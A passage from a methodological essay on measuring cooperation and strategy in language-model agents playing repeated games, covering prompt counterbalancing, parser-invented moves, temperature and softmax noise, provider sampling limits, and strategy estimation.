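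Labelling the moves with neutral letters avoids revealing which one is cooperative, but models choose some letters more often than others. When answering immediately, Qwen3.8 chose an action 29 percentage points less often if its label was J rather than F, and Nemotron chose an action 48 percentage points more often if its label was Z rather than W. Counterbalancing corrects for this by making each letter stand for each move equally often and putting each move first equally often. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) kept the labels A and B and their order fixed, and lists this as an unresolved question. A is the cooperative move in all four of its games, so a habit of choosing A, or whichever move comes first, would be counted as cooperation.

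Random assignment also works on average. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* drew one of six letter pairs for each trial and reshuffled the options every round. With this method, the researcher has to log every draw to measure the bias, and the history becomes harder to follow if a letter changes its meaning during a match.

Whether to tell the model how long the game will last depends on what the researcher wants to compare its play with. A known last round gives a selfish player a reason to defect at the end, and a stated continuation probability δ lets the researcher use the calculations given earlier. With no information about the end, the model has to guess, and there is no clear theoretical benchmark. Stating the expected number of rounds as well as δ helps prevent arithmetic errors like Gemini's.

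A stated goal changes what the experiment measures. Fontana and colleagues told models to get the most points in the long run, whereas Foster listed the earnings with no instruction to maximise them. A model that defects after being told to maximise points may simply be following the instruction, so its choices can be used to test strategic skill but not to estimate concern for others. Without a stated goal, the model has to infer what the experimenter wants. I would not average results from prompts that state a goal with results from prompts that don't.

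 The choice between them belongs in the design as a condition of its own.

The amount of history in the prompt can greatly change how weaker models play. In Fontana and colleagues' study, Llama 2 switched to defection within about ten rounds against an opponent that always defected. When the prompt included the whole history, Llama 2 then gradually returned to cooperation and was cooperating fully after round 50. When the prompt included only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 behaved the same either way. The researchers chose the ten-round window because defection is the only sensible reply to such an opponent. This is a reasonable test of comprehension, but it also selects the prompt that makes the model look most strategic. A short window is also a problem when the strategy is GRIM, because the defection being punished drops out of the prompt after ten rounds.

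For one-shot games, starting a new conversation for each decision keeps the replies independent. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, tested the effect of asking for many decisions at once. Each of four models divided 100 points between itself and another player at 25 different exchange rates, and a score measured how well a single utility function could explain the choices (1 means perfectly). Making all 25 decisions in one reply, instead of one per turn, lowered the score from 0.968 to 0.756 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.994 to 0.889 for Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.000. In a repeated game, the researcher can continue one conversation, which is closer to how people use agents, or paste the history into a fresh prompt each round, which gives more control over what the model sees.

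Wang and colleagues also had the models play the dictator, ultimatum and public goods games and a game about risk, with 100 valid answers per condition. Listing 21 options instead of letting the model choose any number significantly changed the average answer in 55.0 per cent of the combinations of model and role. Adding a persona, such as an age or an occupation, significantly changed it in 35.7 per cent of tests. These percentages include significant differences of any size. In the budget task, six of the eight comparisons between one reply and many turns were significant, but two of those differences were only 0.006 and 0.001. Wang and colleagues recommend free answers where the game allows them, and no persona unless the research question needs one.

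The last decision is whether the model answers at once or reasons first. Immediate answers use fewer tokens and make the token probabilities easy to interpret, but they seem to depend more on surface features of the prompt. Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in 78.4 per cent of its immediate answers in Foster's game. With reasoning, the order mattered mainly when the payoffs gave no reason to prefer either action. However, a model that reasons first can run out of tokens before it answers.

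### Misunderstanding or preference?

If a model cooperates because it has misread the payoffs, its cooperation isn't evidence of its preferences. Fontana and colleagues checked for such misreadings by asking models questions during three 100-round games. The questions covered the rules (such as the lowest possible payoff in a round), past moves (such as what a player did in round 5), and running totals. Most accuracies were between 0.8 and 1.0. Llama 2 did badly on totals when it had to add up the points itself, but almost perfectly when the prompt included the totals.

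Such questions are best asked in a separate copy of the conversation, so that they can't influence the next move. A model may also recite the payoffs correctly and still ignore them when it chooses.

A stronger check is to use a game in which players with any plausible motive would choose the same move. In one of the games in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, both players get 5 if both choose A and nothing if both choose B. If only one chooses A, that player gets 3 and the other gets 1. Choosing A raises both players' payoffs whatever the other player does, so selfish and kind players should both choose it. If a model often chooses B with the labels counterbalanced, it has probably misunderstood the game.

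The researcher can also add to the prompt the fact the model seems to have missed. Suppose a model cooperates at δ = 0.25 after miscalculating the expected length of the game. If it defects when the prompt gives the correct length, the miscalculation explains the cooperation. If it still cooperates, concern for the other player becomes a more likely explanation, but so does a habit learned from text about the prisoner's dilemma.

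### Famous games in disguise

A model may recognise the game and reproduce what people have written about it, then behave differently in a negotiation with the same incentives. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) describes one-shot games with two players and two moves as abundant in training data, and the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are the ones Axelrod used.

Multiplying each payoff by 3 and adding 4 gives 19, 13, 7 and 4. This disguises the game without changing its incentives. The thresholds calculated earlier, δ = 1/2 against GRIM and *a* = 2/3 against a cooperator, stay the same.

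*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied all the payoffs by ten, which should have no effect under standard theory, and found substantial shifts in cooperation across five commercial models. Grok accounted for much of the common effect. In Foster's game, however, a tenfold increase in the prizes changed no model's average share by more than 4.4 points.

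Rescaling the payoffs can shift a model's choices even if the model hadn't recognised the original numbers. Under the logit rule with a fixed λ, larger payoffs make the model choose the better option more often, so cooperation in a one-shot game could rise from 60 to 98 per cent. It couldn't fall from 60 to 40 per cent, because rescaling doesn't change which option is better.

Another check is to change the payoffs but keep the familiar wording of the prisoner's dilemma. If mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 6 instead of 3, cooperating becomes the best reply to a cooperator. A model that still answers that defection is always better is repeating the standard analysis of the prisoner's dilemma instead of using the payoffs in the prompt.

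### Pechon-Elkins and Chun's correction of their own study

Even a well-designed prompt can't produce valid data if the software records moves the model never made. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) compared the first release of their study with the raw transcripts and withdrew several of its main findings. The data came from seven models playing 1,855 games, which included a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a bluffing game and an auction.

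Each reply had a limit of 1,024 tokens, which included hidden reasoning. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking often used them all before it answered. The parser, the code that extracts a move from a reply, then filled in a fixed move without any warning:

| Game | Move recorded for an unusable reply | Share of Kimi K2's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Defect | 78% |
| Bluffing game | Claim 1 and challenge claims of 5 or more | 99.5% |
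| Auction | Bid half the item's value | 88.8% |

When a model gave no valid bid, the parser entered half the value, which is the equilibrium bid, so the model appeared to bid perfectly. In the prisoner's dilemma, the parser's moves made Kimi K2's cooperation seem to fall from 77 to 5 per cent, which the first release described as well-timed strategic defection. They also lowered overall cooperation in the last five rounds to 76 per cent, compared with 89.5 per cent among valid replies. In the bluffing game, the parser supplied 86 per cent of GPT-5-mini's moves.

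Deleting the invented moves does not fully repair such data, because the other models were responding to those moves. Wins over opponents whose moves were invented raised the other models' ratings in the bluffing game by 43 to 176 points. The first release also reported a correlation of −0.95 between skill at bluffing and skill at predicting a partner's confidence, but only four models had enough valid replies in both games, too few for any correlation to reach significance.

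The equilibrium benchmark was also wrong. In the bluffing game, each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims that number or a higher one. Challenging a bluff earns 4 points, and challenging an honest claim loses 2. The first release gave the equilibrium bluffing rate on low numbers (1 to 3) as 34.0 per cent, but this calculation used payoffs that differed from those in the software. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found an equilibrium for the actual game in which players always bluff with a 1 or a 2 and never with a 3, so the correct rate is two thirds.

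This works for a claim of 6, for example, because it leaves the opponent indifferent to challenging. A player with a 1 claims 5 or 6 equally often, so a bluffed 6 has probability 1/12 and an honest 6 has probability 1/6. A third of claims of 6 are therefore bluffs, and a challenge earns 4 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 0 on average. The recorded rate had drifted to 34.4 per cent, partly because the parser's fixed move never bluffs, and this appeared to confirm the wrong benchmark. Among valid replies, the rate was 51.5 per cent in the last two rounds.

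The third error was in the analysis code. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 had played the bluffing game under three descriptions, with ten games for each. The first release reported that neither model ever bluffed under the two new descriptions. In fact, the logs of those games lacked a field that the code needed, and the code reported the missing data as zero. The corrected rates on low numbers reverse the result:

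| Description | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original narrative | 8% | 59% |
| Formal | 67% | 59% |
| Payoffs only | 65% | 58% |

The cause of GPT-4o-mini's jump remains unclear. The new descriptions left out the word "bluff" and, unlike the original, showed the range of legal claims again each round.

### Keeping invented moves out of the data

Each of these errors produced a plausible number, so researchers need to save enough to trace every number back to a reply: the full prompt, the raw reply, the reason the reply ended, the extracted move and a flag for whether the reply supports that move. Ye and colleagues save most of this, but their simulation records a defection when a reply is still unreadable after one retry. A persona layout that caused more unreadable replies would therefore look less cooperative. To rule this out, readers need the rate of unreadable replies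 in each condition.

Researchers should not fill in a missing move. In a repeated game, if a retry fails, the safest course is to stop the match and keep only the rounds before the failure, for both players.

Many studies discard invalid replies and keep sampling until they have enough valid ones. This is better than inventing moves, but it can still bias the result. Suppose a model would cooperate 60 per cent of the time and reasons at greater length when it defects. If the limit on reply length cuts off 30 per cent of the defections and 5 per cent of the cooperative replies, the valid replies show 67 per cent cooperation. A researcher who reports that 15 per cent of replies were invalid can say that the true rate is between 57 and 72 per cent. Of the 12 published studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, only four reported the proportion of invalid answers.

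Scripted players can catch errors in the analysis. If logs from TFT and ALLD players go through the same parser and estimator as the models' logs, the estimates should recover those strategies. A deliberately empty log should produce an error message instead of a zero. Any equilibrium benchmark should be calculated from the payoffs in the code that ran the games.

### A factorial plan for a small team

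A factorial design combines every version of each feature with every version of the others, so that each match provides information about all of them. Five features with two versions each give 32 prompt variants:

| Feature | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Letter for cooperation | First letter of the pair | Second letter of the pair |
| Listing order | Cooperation first | Defection first |
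| Payoff layout | Sentences | Matrix |
| Payoffs | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 19, 13, 7, 4 |
| Past rounds | Moves only | Moves and running totals |

Four letter pairs, each used in eight variants, are enough. The two variants that differ only in the meaning of the letters should use the same pair, so that a preference for one letter cancels out.

Each variant plays ten matches of ten rounds. Five are against the opponent from the previous section that defects in rounds 3 and 8, and five are against ALLD to make mutual defection more likely. The prompt can state δ = 0.9 and explain that all ten rounds will be played but only those before a randomly drawn end will count. This keeps the horizon uncertain without deceiving the model or losing data from the later rounds.

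The plan requires 320 matches and 3,200 decisions per model. If the correlation within variants is 0.5, the 320 opening moves provide about as much information as 58 independent moves. With the same number of matches spread over 12 variants, that figure would be about 23. To estimate the effect of one feature, the team compares the 160 matches that use the feature's first version with the 160 that use its second. For opening moves, the margin of error in this comparison is about 11 percentage points if the five features explain most of the differences between variants, and larger if they don't.

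Reasoning mode and a stated goal change what the experiment measures, so the team should repeat the whole plan for each combination it cares about and report the results separately. All four combinations take 12,800 decisions per model. If that is too many, the team can run only the 16 variants in which an even number of features use their second version, provided that each letter pair still has both meanings equally often. This halves the number of decisions and still separates the effects of the five features from one another.

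The team should first run a pilot with the longest prompts and the intended token limit. If 100 pilot replies are all valid, the true rate of invalid replies is probably below 3 per cent. During the pilot, the team should also ask the comprehension questions and decide how large an effect of layout or lettering it will tolerate. If the effect in the full run is larger than that, the team should report the range of cooperation rates across the variants alongside the average.

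## Temperature and token probabilities as the noise term

The researcher must also decide how to interpret the randomness in the valid replies. In a study of people, the choice precision λ covers every reason a subject might choose differently when offered the same options twice. When the subject is a language model, λ also depends on the temperature setting.

### From random shocks to softmax probabilities

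Buchanan and Foster derive the connection for a model that answers with a single token. Let *u*ᵢ be the logit score of token *i*. Suppose a chooser adds a random shock to every score and takes the token with the highest total:

*U*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ + τεᵢ

The shocks εᵢ are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below *z* is exp(−exp(−*z*)). Token *i* wins if every other shock εⱼ is below εᵢ + (*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ)/τ. For a given εᵢ, the probability of this is a product of Gumbel probabilities, one for each rival token. Averaging the product over all possible values of εᵢ, with the substitution *t* = exp(−εᵢ), gives

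P(*i*) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−*Kt*) d*t* = 1/*K*, where *K* = Σⱼ exp((*u*ⱼ − *u*ᵢ)/τ)

Written out, 1/*K* is exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/τ). This is the token-sampling formula described earlier, known as softmax.

The proof does not establish that a model has preferences. It holds for any next token, including the next word of a recipe. The substantive assumption comes afterwards, when Buchanan and Foster suppose that the scores of the answer tokens follow a stable utility function:

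*u*ᵢ = κ*V*ᵢ + ζ

Here *V*ᵢ is the utility of option *i*, κ converts utility into logit units, and ζ is a constant that all tokens in the prompt share, so it cancels out of every comparison. Whether real scores behave like this has to be tested.

### Only κ/τ can be estimated from choices

Substituting the second formula into the first gives choice probabilities that depend on κ*V*ᵢ/τ, so the fitted λ is κ/τ. A model with κ = 1 at temperature 1 and a model with κ = 0.5 at temperature 0.5 have the same choice probabilities, and a researcher who doesn't know the temperature can't tell them apart, however many replies they collect.

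Suppose a player values each of the other player's points at *a* = 0.4 of one of her own. One option gives her 4 more points than the alternative and gives the other player 5 fewer, so its utility to her is 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 2 points higher. If a language model with these preferences scores that option's token 1 higher than the alternative's, κ is 0.5. The table shows what a researcher would estimate at three temperatures, given enough choices of this kind with different payoffs.

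| τ | Probability of the better option | Fitted weight on own points (λ) | Fitted weight on the other's points | Ratio (*a*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The scores are the same in all three rows. Temperature multiplies both weights by the same factor, so their ratio, the social-preference parameter, doesn't change. Estimates of λ vary with temperature, so it is a mistake to compare them with estimates for people. If people in the same game had λ = 0.8, a researcher could match them exactly by setting τ to 0.625 and would learn nothing about the model from the match.

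### Six tests on twelve models

Buchanan and Foster tested whether the scores follow a utility function by asking twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios. Each prompt gave the portfolios' expected returns and standard deviations and ended with "I choose Option". For the seven models with public weights, they read the scores of the answer tokens directly. For the five commercial models, all older than those in Foster's matching pennies study, they mostly estimated the probabilities from repeated replies. The models answered without reasoning, at τ = 1.

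| Test | What a consistent chooser does | Range of scores (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers with one of the listed labels | 0.758–1.000 |
| Monotonicity | Prefers a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | Passes through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Prefers A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C | 0.857–1.000 |
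| Reflexivity | Chooses equally often between two identical portfolios | 0.000–0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third one is added | 0.122–0.920 |

The models did badly on the last two tests. With identical portfolios, most of them strongly favoured one position in the list. Position mattered less when the options differed in value. In the seven models with public weights, position decided none of the 1,260 comparisons in which one portfolio was clearly better, 14 per cent of those that traded return against risk, and 42 per cent of those between portfolios of equal estimated utility. Studies of social preferences depend on choices of the last two kinds, because a choice that is obvious to everyone gives no information about *a*.

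The independence and reflexivity scores also depend on κ/τ. If a model's score for the first of two identical options is 1 higher than for the second, its reflexivity is 0.24 at τ = 0.5, 0.54 at τ = 1 and 0.76 at τ = 2. The monotonicity, continuity and transitivity tests use only which option has the higher probability, so temperature does not affect them. Gemma 4 31B had the largest κ of the twelve models (1.48), the worst independence score and a reflexivity of zero. Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest κ (0.039) and the best score on both tests, but part of its apparent consistency comes from responding weakly to everything. A model with a large κ can still score well. A version of Llama that Buchanan and Foster trained to have κ = 1 reached 0.994 on reflexivity.

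Position bias can also distort estimates of λ even after counterbalancing. In Buchanan and Foster's estimates, being listed first added about 1.38 logit units to an option's score in Qwen3 14B. Suppose such a model would score the better option 1 logit unit higher without position bias. It then chooses that option 92 per cent of the time when it comes first and 41 per cent when it comes second. The average is 66 per cent, which would give an estimate of λ = 0.33 in the earlier example instead of 0.5. Averaging the log-odds of the two orders gives the correct estimate, as does including a separate coefficient for position in the regression.

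For the risk estimates, Buchanan and Foster used the utility function *V* = μ − β(μ² + σ²), where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk-averse, with β between 0.0031 for Qwen3 8B and 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose a model must choose between a portfolio with a return of 4 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 and one with a return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 40. It should take the riskier portfolio if its β is below 0.0049, so Qwen3 8B should take the riskier one and Ministral 3 8B the safer one.

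To check the method, Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two known values of β, 0.0001 and 0.0045, and recovered 0.000087 and 0.00456. The method can evidently measure a stable utility function when a model has one. In the original models, however, β changed with the wording of the prompt. Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 under both alternative prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B had values of 0.0091, 0.0058 and 0.0002 under three wordings. Differences this large within one model make the ranking of the twelve models doubtful.

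### When the model reasons first

The correspondence between λ and κ/τ applies to a single token. In reasoning mode, the probability of cooperating is an average over all the reasoning texts the model might write:

P(C) = Σᵣ P(*r*) × P(C | *r*)

Here *r* is a reasoning text, and P(C | *r*) is the probability that the model cooperates after writing it. Temperature affects every token of the text as well as the final letter, so P(*r*) is a product of hundreds or thousands of probabilities that all depend on τ.

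This can reverse the effect of temperature. Suppose a model's reasoning can open with any of eight words, and the opening word determines the final move. At τ = 1, seven of the words have a probability of 10 per cent each and lead to cooperation, while the eighth has a probability of 30 per cent and leads to defection, so the model cooperates 70 per cent of the time. The next table compares this model with one that answers immediately and also cooperates 70 per cent of the time at τ = 1.

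| τ | Cooperation when answering at once | Cooperation when reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 80% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 44% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature favours the single most likely opening, even though the other openings together have most of the probability. A researcher who fitted a utility function to the final moves would conclude that the model prefers cooperation at τ = 1 and defection at τ = 0.5. So in reasoning mode, even the ratio of two utility weights may depend on the temperature.

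In *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, Huang, Xia and Kong (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini in what ratio to mix two alloys. The model worked out 2:1, which was not among the options because the answer key gave the ratio in reverse, as 1:2. At temperature 0, it chose the wrong option, 2:2, in 19 of 20 replies. At temperature 1, it chose 1:2 in four of 20 replies, and in at least one of those it had reinterpreted the ratio as its inverse.

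The main experiment on choice noise in Huang and colleagues' study used a task with correct answers. Two boxes contain known numbers of red and blue balls, someone draws a ball from one of them, and GPT-4o-mini has to say which box it came from. The researchers asked each of 400 versions 20 times at each of three temperatures. They then fitted a logit curve, called a quantal response function in this literature, relating the model's choices to the correct probability. The estimated λ was infinite at τ = 0, 13.25 at τ = 0.5 and 8.93 at τ = 1. When one box has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the fitted curves imply that the model chooses it 99.5 per cent of the time at τ = 0.5 and 97 per cent at τ = 1.

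Huang and colleagues conclude that the model follows quantal response theory, with λ playing the role of 1/τ. The evidence that λ plays this role is weak. If λ were proportional to 1/τ, halving the temperature would double λ, but the estimate rose by a factor of only 1.48. The standard errors are so large that the true factor could be 2 or 1. The prompt also told the model to show its calculations before answering, so the formula for a single token didn't apply. Much of the noise may have come from arithmetic errors.

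Reasoning can also change the estimates at a fixed temperature. When Buchanan and Foster had four of their models explain themselves before choosing, κ rose in all four, from 0.039 to 0.182 in Llama 3.1 8B but only from 0.249 to 0.260 in Gemma 2 9B. Risk aversion fell in two models and rose in the other two. The effect of an option's position grew in every model, and in Qwen3 8B it switched from favouring the first option to favouring the second. An estimate from immediate answers is therefore a poor guide to the same model's choices after reasoning.

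### What happens at temperature zero

Many studies set the temperature to zero so that other researchers can reproduce their results, but this creates a problem for estimation. If a model always chooses the option with the higher utility, the likelihood keeps rising as λ increases, so it has no maximum. With ten choices and a utility gap of 2 in each, the probability of the model's choices is 28 per cent at λ = 1, 83 per cent at λ = 2 and 97.6 per cent at λ = 3. The software either reports an error or stops at some large value of λ that depends on its settings. An estimator of strategies has a similar problem, because the estimated implementation error is zero.

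The estimate of the social-preference parameter is also less precise, because choices without errors only place it in a range. Suppose a model playing one-shot games with the payoffs used throughout cooperates against a sure defector but not against a sure cooperator. Its *a* must be between 1/4 and 2/3, and repeating the same two questions will not narrow that range. The researcher needs more payoff tables, with thresholds inside the range.

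Estimators sometimes return a finite λ at temperature zero. That λ mostly measures how badly the utility function fits, for example because position bias looks like random error in a counterbalanced design.

Temperature zero does not guarantee identical replies either. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated prompts for summaries, advice and other short texts 20 or 30 times. At temperature zero, the number of different texts was on average 24 per cent of the number of runs for GPT-4o-mini, or about seven texts in 30 runs. It was 9 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, which ran on a local machine with fixed random seeds. Nicholson attributes such variation partly to the way servers group requests and to rounding, which can make a sum depend slightly on the order in which the numbers are added.

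A tiny difference in a score changes the output only when two tokens are nearly tied. This can happen only once in a one-letter answer, so such an answer should vary less than Nicholson's texts did. It can happen many times in a long reasoning text, where one changed word can lead to a different conclusion. The resulting errors don't follow the logit rule, and the researcher can't control how often they occur.

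### Truncation and settings that providers have removed

Another setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens before sampling, keeping only the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than *p*. If *p* is 0.9 and a model would cooperate 92 per cent of the time, cooperation is the only move left, and the recorded rate is 100 per cent. At 88 per cent, both moves remain. With the same *p* and λ = 0.5, every choice with a utility gap above about 4.4 points would look certain. The cutoff raises the estimated λ and hides rare moves, such as an occasional defection after mutual cooperation. Buchanan and Foster kept top-p at 1, which removes nothing.

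Researchers cannot change these settings on many recent commercial models. LiteLLM is software that connects programs to many providers' models, and its guide *Day 0 Support* lists temperature and top-p as unsupported for Claude Opus 5, as they were for Opus 4.8. For Claude Fable 5.1, any value other than the default produces an error, according to LiteLLM's documentation. GPT-6 Astra accepts no temperature while reasoning is on, according to LiteLLM. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes an error message that limits GPT-5 nano to the default temperature of 1.

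Other interfaces accept a temperature setting but ignore it. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that the service does this for that model. The software developer Schmalbach reports the same policy in Google's documentation for Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and adds that later generations will return an error. An error is safer for research, because a researcher who tries five temperatures on an interface that ignores them will get five similar sets of results and may report that the model's preferences are robust to temperature.

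Providers instead offer a setting for how much the model reasons. Economist Writing Every Day's *Temperature vs thinking level for LLM products* (2026) explains that this setting controls how long the model may work on a hidden draft, and that Google advises Gemini 3 users to leave the temperature at 1 because lower values can make the draft loop. Changing the amount of reasoning may change λ, but it may also change the preference itself, so it can't replace temperature as a control on noise. Users can still turn reasoning off on some models, including Claude Opus 5 when the effort setting is "high" or lower, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*.

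Token probabilities are also hard to get from commercial models. Buchanan and Foster got them from Google but report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces provide none. OpenAI's support varies by model, though. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user quotes an error message that reasoning models do not support token probabilities, but confirms receiving some from GPT-5.1.

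When the provider controls sampling, λ describes the service as a whole. If the provider changed its sampling rule, λ would change even if the model's weights stayed the same, and the researcher could not tell whether the rule or the weights had changed.

### Reading probabilities, sampling at τ = 1, or varying τ

If a model has public weights and answers immediately, reading its token probabilities is the best method. One calculation gives the exact choice probability for a prompt, whereas estimating a probability of 0.73 with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,000 sampled replies. The token probabilities also reveal rare moves that sampling would probably miss, and the researcher can then calculate the probabilities for any temperature.

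A model may have several tokens for one answer, such as "A" with and without a space before it, and the researcher has to add up their probabilities. Some probability may also go to tokens that aren't answers (about a quarter in Llama 3.1 70B). The researcher should report this share, as with other invalid replies.

Reading probabilities is much less useful in reasoning mode. After the model has written its reasoning, the probabilities of the final letter give only P(C | *r*) for that one text, and this value is often close to 0 or 1. To estimate P(C), the researcher has to sample many complete texts.

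Sampling at τ = 1 works with or without reasoning, and with interfaces that fix the temperature at that value. For immediate answers, λ then equals κ, which makes models somewhat easier to compare if they face the same prompts and payoffs. However, it requires many replies. A reply provides the most information about the logit gap when the model is nearly indifferent. At a choice probability of 50 per cent, it provides about 25 times as much as at 99 per cent. Buchanan and Foster therefore suggest a broad first round of questions, then a second round focused on payoffs near the estimated point of indifference.

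Varying the temperature does not help to estimate the preferences of a model that answers in one token, because the effect is known in advance. It is still an easy way to check the software. The log-odds multiplied by τ should be the same at every setting, as they are in the earlier example (2 × 0.5, 1 × 1 and 0.5 × 2). If they aren't, the interface may not be applying the temperature, or it may be truncating unlikely tokens. In reasoning mode, the effect can't be predicted, so trying several temperatures tests whether the estimated preferences depend on the setting.

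In either case, an estimate of λ is uninterpretable without the temperature, top-p and reasoning setting that produced it.

### Can temperature imitate differences between people?

Some researchers raise the temperature to make a model's replies as varied as those of a group of people. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested whether this works with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. The experiment covered all 360 combinations of six model sizes, five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.3, two levels of compression, base and post-trained versions, and three descriptions of the game. For each combination, 24 groups of four simulated players played a ten-round public goods game. Each player had 20 tokens per round, and every token in the common pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four.

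Teo compared the models' contributions with those of 96 people in St. Gallen who had played the same game, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. This is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and it is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. The average distance was between 0.40 and 0.52 at every model size. Higher temperatures increased the spread of first-round contributions, but all the settings together explained only 15 per cent of the differences in spread. Contributions also moved in opposite directions over time. People contributed 0.91 tokens less with each round, while the models' contributions rose by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens on average.

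In a second game, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. People's first guesses average about 37 and form several clusters, which economists usually explain by how many steps ahead different people reason. Each Qwen model mostly guessed one or two numbers. The largest model almost always guessed 44.44, at every temperature.

Teo concludes that temperature adds noise around one way of playing, whereas human variety comes from different people playing in different ways. This describes the Qwen models well, but it isn't a mathematical limit on sampling. If a model gave high scores to both "0" and "10", its replies would form two clusters at τ = 1. For a one-token answer, temperature cannot change the order of the probabilities, so the most common answer stays the most common. Even two clusters would not imitate people in a repeated game,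 because someone who contributes nothing in round one often does the same in round two, while independent draws are uncorrelated across rounds.

Pooling replies from different models and settings raised Teo's measure of relative dispersion from 0.109 for a single combination of model and settings to 0.179, closer to the 0.200 for people. But a mixture of model sizes and temperatures could produce a similar amount of variation without containing anything like the human types.

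Compression, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, had no significant effect on average in the public goods game. But in the guessing game, the model with 3 billion parameters guessed about 0.9 on average with 4-bit weights, 44.5 with 8-bit weights and 39.2 with 16-bit weights. A researcher who runs a compressed model locally should therefore check its choices against a less compressed version before attributing them to the model.

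## Estimating a strategy from moves

Researchers use four procedures to try to recover the strategy behind a model's moves, once they have valid moves and know the settings that produced them. Each procedure can find only the kind of strategy it allows for.

| Procedure | What the researcher collects | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | The next move after each possible last round | Only the last round matters |
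| SFEM | Whole games | Every player follows some strategy on a list, with random errors |
| Trained classifier | Whole games, plus simulated games for training | The real players resemble the simulated ones |
| Complete strategy | A strategy that the model writes, or a program that a search fits to its moves | The model plays as it writes, or a program that predicts the moves also describes the strategy |

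### Counting moves after each possible last round

The most direct procedure, used by Pal and colleagues, is to describe the previous round, ask the model for its next move and count the cooperative replies. With their fifty replies per question, a share near one half has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and even if all fifty replies are cooperative, the true rate could still be 94 per cent.

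The questions cover histories that two cooperative players would never reach, but they can't be used to detect strategies with a longer memory, such as tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. The procedure also assumes that a model responds to a described round as it would to one it had played.

A researcher can instead count moves in real games. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* did this for five commercial models, each playing ten-round games against a copy of itself. It summarised the four conditional probabilities with three contrasts. If *p*(CD) is the probability of cooperating after the player cooperated and the partner defected, they are:

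reciprocity = [*p*(CC) + *p*(DC) − *p*(CD) − *p*(DD)] / 2

persistence = [*p*(CC) + *p*(CD) − *p*(DC) − *p*(DD)] / 2

matching = [*p*(CC) + *p*(DD) − *p*(CD) − *p*(DC)] / 2

Tit-for-tat (TFT) scores 1 on reciprocity and 0 on matching and persistence. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) scores 1 on matching and 0 on reciprocity and persistence, and grim trigger (GRIM) scores 1/2 on all three. Persistence was larger than reciprocity in all five models, and the study concludes that the models respond more to their own last move than to their partner's.

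Pooling games can also produce high persistence. If a model always cooperates in half its games and always defects in the other half, its pooled persistence is 1, although it never responds to its own last move. The study pooled games with different persona prompts, and Qwen3 235B cooperated 7 per cent of the time when told it was cooperative and 80 per cent when told it was selfish. Much of Qwen's persistence may come from combining these games. Counting moves separately for each persona would remove that part.

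### The SFEM likelihood

SFEM uses whole games and a list of candidate strategies. Let φₖ be the share of subjects who follow strategy *k*, and let β be the probability that a subject makes the move its strategy prescribes, so that the implementation error is 1 − β. If strategy *k* matches *m*ᵢₖ of subject *i*'s moves and misses *n*ᵢₖ, the log-likelihood is

ln *L* = Σᵢ ln Σₖ φₖ β^(*m*ᵢₖ) (1 − β)^(*n*ᵢₖ)

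The inner sum is the probability of one subject's moves, averaged over the strategies the subject might be following. The software searches for the shares and the β that maximise the total, with the shares adding up to 1. A common method starts from a guess and calculates how probable each strategy is for each subject. It averages those probabilities to get new shares, updates β from the expected proportion of matches, and repeats until the estimates barely change. Work on language models usually treats each game as a subject.

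Here is one game, with the moves that three strategies prescribe given what had already happened in it:

| | Rounds 1 to 10 | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's moves | CCDCCDDDDD | |
| Player's moves | CCCDDDDCDD | |
| GRIM prescribes | CCCDDDDDDD | 9 |
| WSLS prescribes | CCCDDDCCDC | 8 |
| TFT prescribes | CCCDCCDDDD | 7 |

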